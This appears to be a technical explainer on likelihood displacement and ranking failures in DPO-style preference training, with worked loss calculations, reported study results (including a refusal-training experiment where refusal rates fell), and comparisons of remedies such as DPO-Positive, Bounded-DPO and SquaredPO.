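Suppose the reference log-probabilities are −10 for the preferred response and −11 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −14 and −20. The gap grows from 1 to 6, so $m$ is 5, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474. Yet the preferred response is now about 55 times less likely ($e^4$). Together, the two responses have lost almost 99% of their probability to responses that no one ranked. Moving to −9 and −15 would have given the same loss while making the preferred response 2.7 times more likely.

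A partial list of classes has the same weakness when the loss normalises over the listed classes only.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log-probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. This is harmless if the probability goes to equally good responses.

The simplest experiments used one prompt and one-token answers. Training the model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and raised the probability of other tokens, including "Yes".

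The last layer's weights help to explain this. Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (2, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes". Training on the pair moves the features in the direction of the "No" weights minus the "Never" weights, which is (−1, −1). If the weights stay fixed, one step in this direction changes the logit of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +2. "No" rises by 2 relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises by 3 relative to "No".

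For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's internal features that measures how similar the two responses in a pair are. They trained on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different level of similarity. The more similar the paired responses were, the more probability the preferred responses lost. Training on pairs with low similarity raised the preferred responses' probability.

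Their refusal experiment shows the practical danger. They had each of two chat models answer unsafe prompts twice, and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose between them. Training with DPO then lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, although it was meant only to make the models refuse. These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on test prompts were similar.

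Later studies have found the same effect on new data. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that, in every combination of model and dataset, DPO widened the gap between preferred and rejected responses on held-out pairs and made human-written responses less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a small model, Pythia-410M, and found that the gap grew by 14.45 while the preferred responses' log-probability fell by 11.90. Unrelated responses lost even more, and the model's most likely output gained 5.85. This agrees with a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) that probability can shift to unranked outputs that were already likely.

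The effect also occurs with losses that aren't computed on pairs. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), correct responses became less likely during reinforcement learning even as the reward rose.

### Does the preferred response end up ahead?

DPO doesn't even guarantee the order of the two responses. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It was below 60% for a range of preference-trained models on common datasets. On one validation set, four such models scored 40% to 42%, partly because preferred responses are usually longer and longer responses tend to have lower total probability. Averaging the log-probability over tokens raised the scores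 to 53% or 54%, barely better than chance.

DPO can lower its loss without correcting the order of two responses, because the loss measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −30 and the rejected one −10, and DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ moves them to −28 and −14. The preferred response has gained 6 on the rejected one, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.437, but the rejected response is still far more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model puts the rejected response ahead by $c$, the order is right only when the loss is at or below $\log(1 + e^{-\beta c})$, which is 0.127 in this example.

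In one study of models trained with DPO, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered training pairs had switched to the correct order by the point of lowest validation loss. The commonly reported "reward accuracy" doesn't show this, because it counts a pair as correct whenever training has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, even if the rejected one is still more likely. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses this kind of accuracy and notes that it can improve while both responses become less likely.

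Perfect training wouldn't always correct the order either. If 60% of raters prefer one response to another and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal DPO model multiplies the reference model's odds for the preferred response by $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58. If the rejected response started out 100 times as likely, it is still more likely after training.

Higher ranking accuracy also doesn't always mean better generated text. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and text quality rose together early in training, but later accuracy kept rising while quality fell.

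A model with too few adjustable parameters can also rank responses in the wrong order. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses and a single parameter, in which DPO assigned the best response a probability of 0.21, the lowest of the three. This did not happen when all three pairs of responses appeared equally often in the data.

More recent results are more favorable to longer rankings. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), every method that trained on ranked lists of responses brought the model's order closer to the target order. This is evidence that the two orders agree better over the whole list, but it doesn't show whether they agree better on second place in particular.

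### Adding a term for absolute probability

The most direct remedy for displacement is to add cross-entropy on the preferred response, $-\alpha\log\pi(y^+ \mid x)$. DPO-Positive instead subtracts a penalty from $\beta m$ when the preferred response's probability falls below its reference value. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bounded-DPO, which replaces the rejected response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference values, so pushing the current value towards zero soon barely reduces the loss.

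The table applies these losses to the earlier example, with $\beta = 0.1$. Each column gives the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses.

| Loss | −10, −11 (start) | −14, −20 | −9, −15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| DPO plus cross-entropy, α = 1 | 10.693 | 14.474 | 9.474 |
| DPO-Positive, penalty weight 5 | 0.693 | 1.701 | 0.474 |
| Bounded-DPO, equal mixture | 0.693 | 0.872 | 0.613 |

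All three remedies favour raising the preferred response's probability, but Cho and colleagues point out weaknesses in the first two. With these settings, the cross-entropy term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO, so it dominates training. Under DPO-Positive, the model can still offset the penalty by making the rejected response even less likely. In the example, moving that response to −40 brings the loss for a preferred response at −14 back to 0.474.

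For a single pair, Bounded-DPO guarantees that the preferred response keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability, provided the loss falls at every step. With an equal mixture, that share is half.

Mouiche and Bahi compared several other remedies on Pythia-410M. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets. Their own method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push on a rejected response once that response is very unlikely. The table gives changes in log-probability.

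| Method | Gap | Preferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| IPO, a DPO variant | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

DPO has the largest gap and the worst side effects, so the gap alone is a poor measure of success.

Another approach changes how the loss measures distance from the reference model. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) derive a condition this measure must meet to resist displacement, and use it to build a loss called SquaredPO. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

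With GPT-4 as the judge, SquaredPO's summaries beat the original model's 51.0% of the time after four passes, while DPO's beat them 34.7% of the time. After one pass, DPO was slightly ahead. The condition is necessary, but it hasn't been proven sufficient. In the worked example, SquaredPO's loss is almost zero at −14 and −20, so the loss doesn't rule out displacement.

Preventing displacement doesn't reliably make a model more capable. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared DPO variants on school mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO-Positive scored 3.85 points higher than DPO, and Cal-DPO scored 2.40 points higher, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

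The choice of data may matter as much as the loss. In the refusal experiment, adding cross-entropy prevented the drop in refusals, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate more.

### Losses on the order of next tokens

Other methods rank the tokens at a single step, which is much closer to ranking a classifier's classes. The nearest case is a model that sorts search results. *FIRST* (2024) labels up to 20 passages with letters and sorts them by the letters' logits at the first output token. It trains those logits with a weighted pairwise logistic loss plus the usual cross-entropy. *DecisionRank* (2026) trains first-token logits the same way and adds distillation from a larger model.

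The order can also come from the text itself. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) uses a pairwise hinge loss to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear, with all of them above the rest of the vocabulary. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) trains a similar order on a separate output layer, so its loss does not directly set the order of the logits used to choose the next token.

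The clearest test of order against values is *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (Han, Wu and Huang, 2026). A student model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and at each step a larger teacher ranks its own eight most likely next tokens. The student trains on a pairwise logistic loss for each of the seven neighbouring pairs in that ranking. The loss uses the teacher's probabilities only to determine the order.

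Han and colleagues tested six pairs of Qwen3 models on three mathematics competitions. For all six pairs, training on the order scored higher than matching the teacher's probabilities for the same eight tokens, by 0.3 to 2.9 points on average across the competitions. The smallest gains could easily be due to chance. For one pair, probability matching scored 38.1%, the neighbouring-pairs loss 40.7% and the Plackett-Luce loss 40.6%, so the choice between those two ranking losses made almost no difference there.

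Han and colleagues also measured how closely the student's token order matched the teacher's on text the student had written. By the end of training, the order-trained student had a higher Kendall's tau with the teacher than the probability-matched student did, although its probabilities were further from the teacher's. The two students agreed with the teacher on the top token about equally often. They did not report agreement on the second-ranked token.

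The loss ignores tokens outside the teacher's top eight, so one of those could in principle rank first. But the order-trained student's top eight overlapped more with the teacher's, probably because the student already ranked most of the teacher's eight tokens highly before training.

### What carries over to image classifiers

Displacement can happen in an image classifier too. The experiments with one-token answers are already classification problems, and Mouiche and Bahi reproduced a similar shift of probability in a simple linear classifier. A loss that only ranks cat above dog could therefore lower both and leave ship ranked first. Cross-entropy on the true label counters this for first place, and a Plackett-Luce term over all the remaining classes counters it for second.

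The problem with the reference model is specific to DPO. On a classifier's logits, the pairwise logistic loss is below $\log 2$ only if the pair is in the right order, whereas the DPO loss starts at $\log 2$ regardless of the order.

A rejected response also differs from a class that is meant to rank second. A designer who wants dog second wants it above every class except cat, but a rejected response is only known to be worse than the preferred one. A loss could rank the rejected response $y^-$ second among all responses without listing them, because their probabilities add up to 1. Excluding the preferred response $y^+$, the rejected response's share of the remaining probability is $\pi(y^-)/(1-\pi(y^+))$. Training the model to increase that share would teach it to produce the response that people rejected.

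Checking the result is harder still. Researchers can find an image classifier's second choice by sorting its 1,000 logits. For a language model, they can compute the probability of any response they have, but they usually can't tell which of the responses they haven't seen would rank above it.
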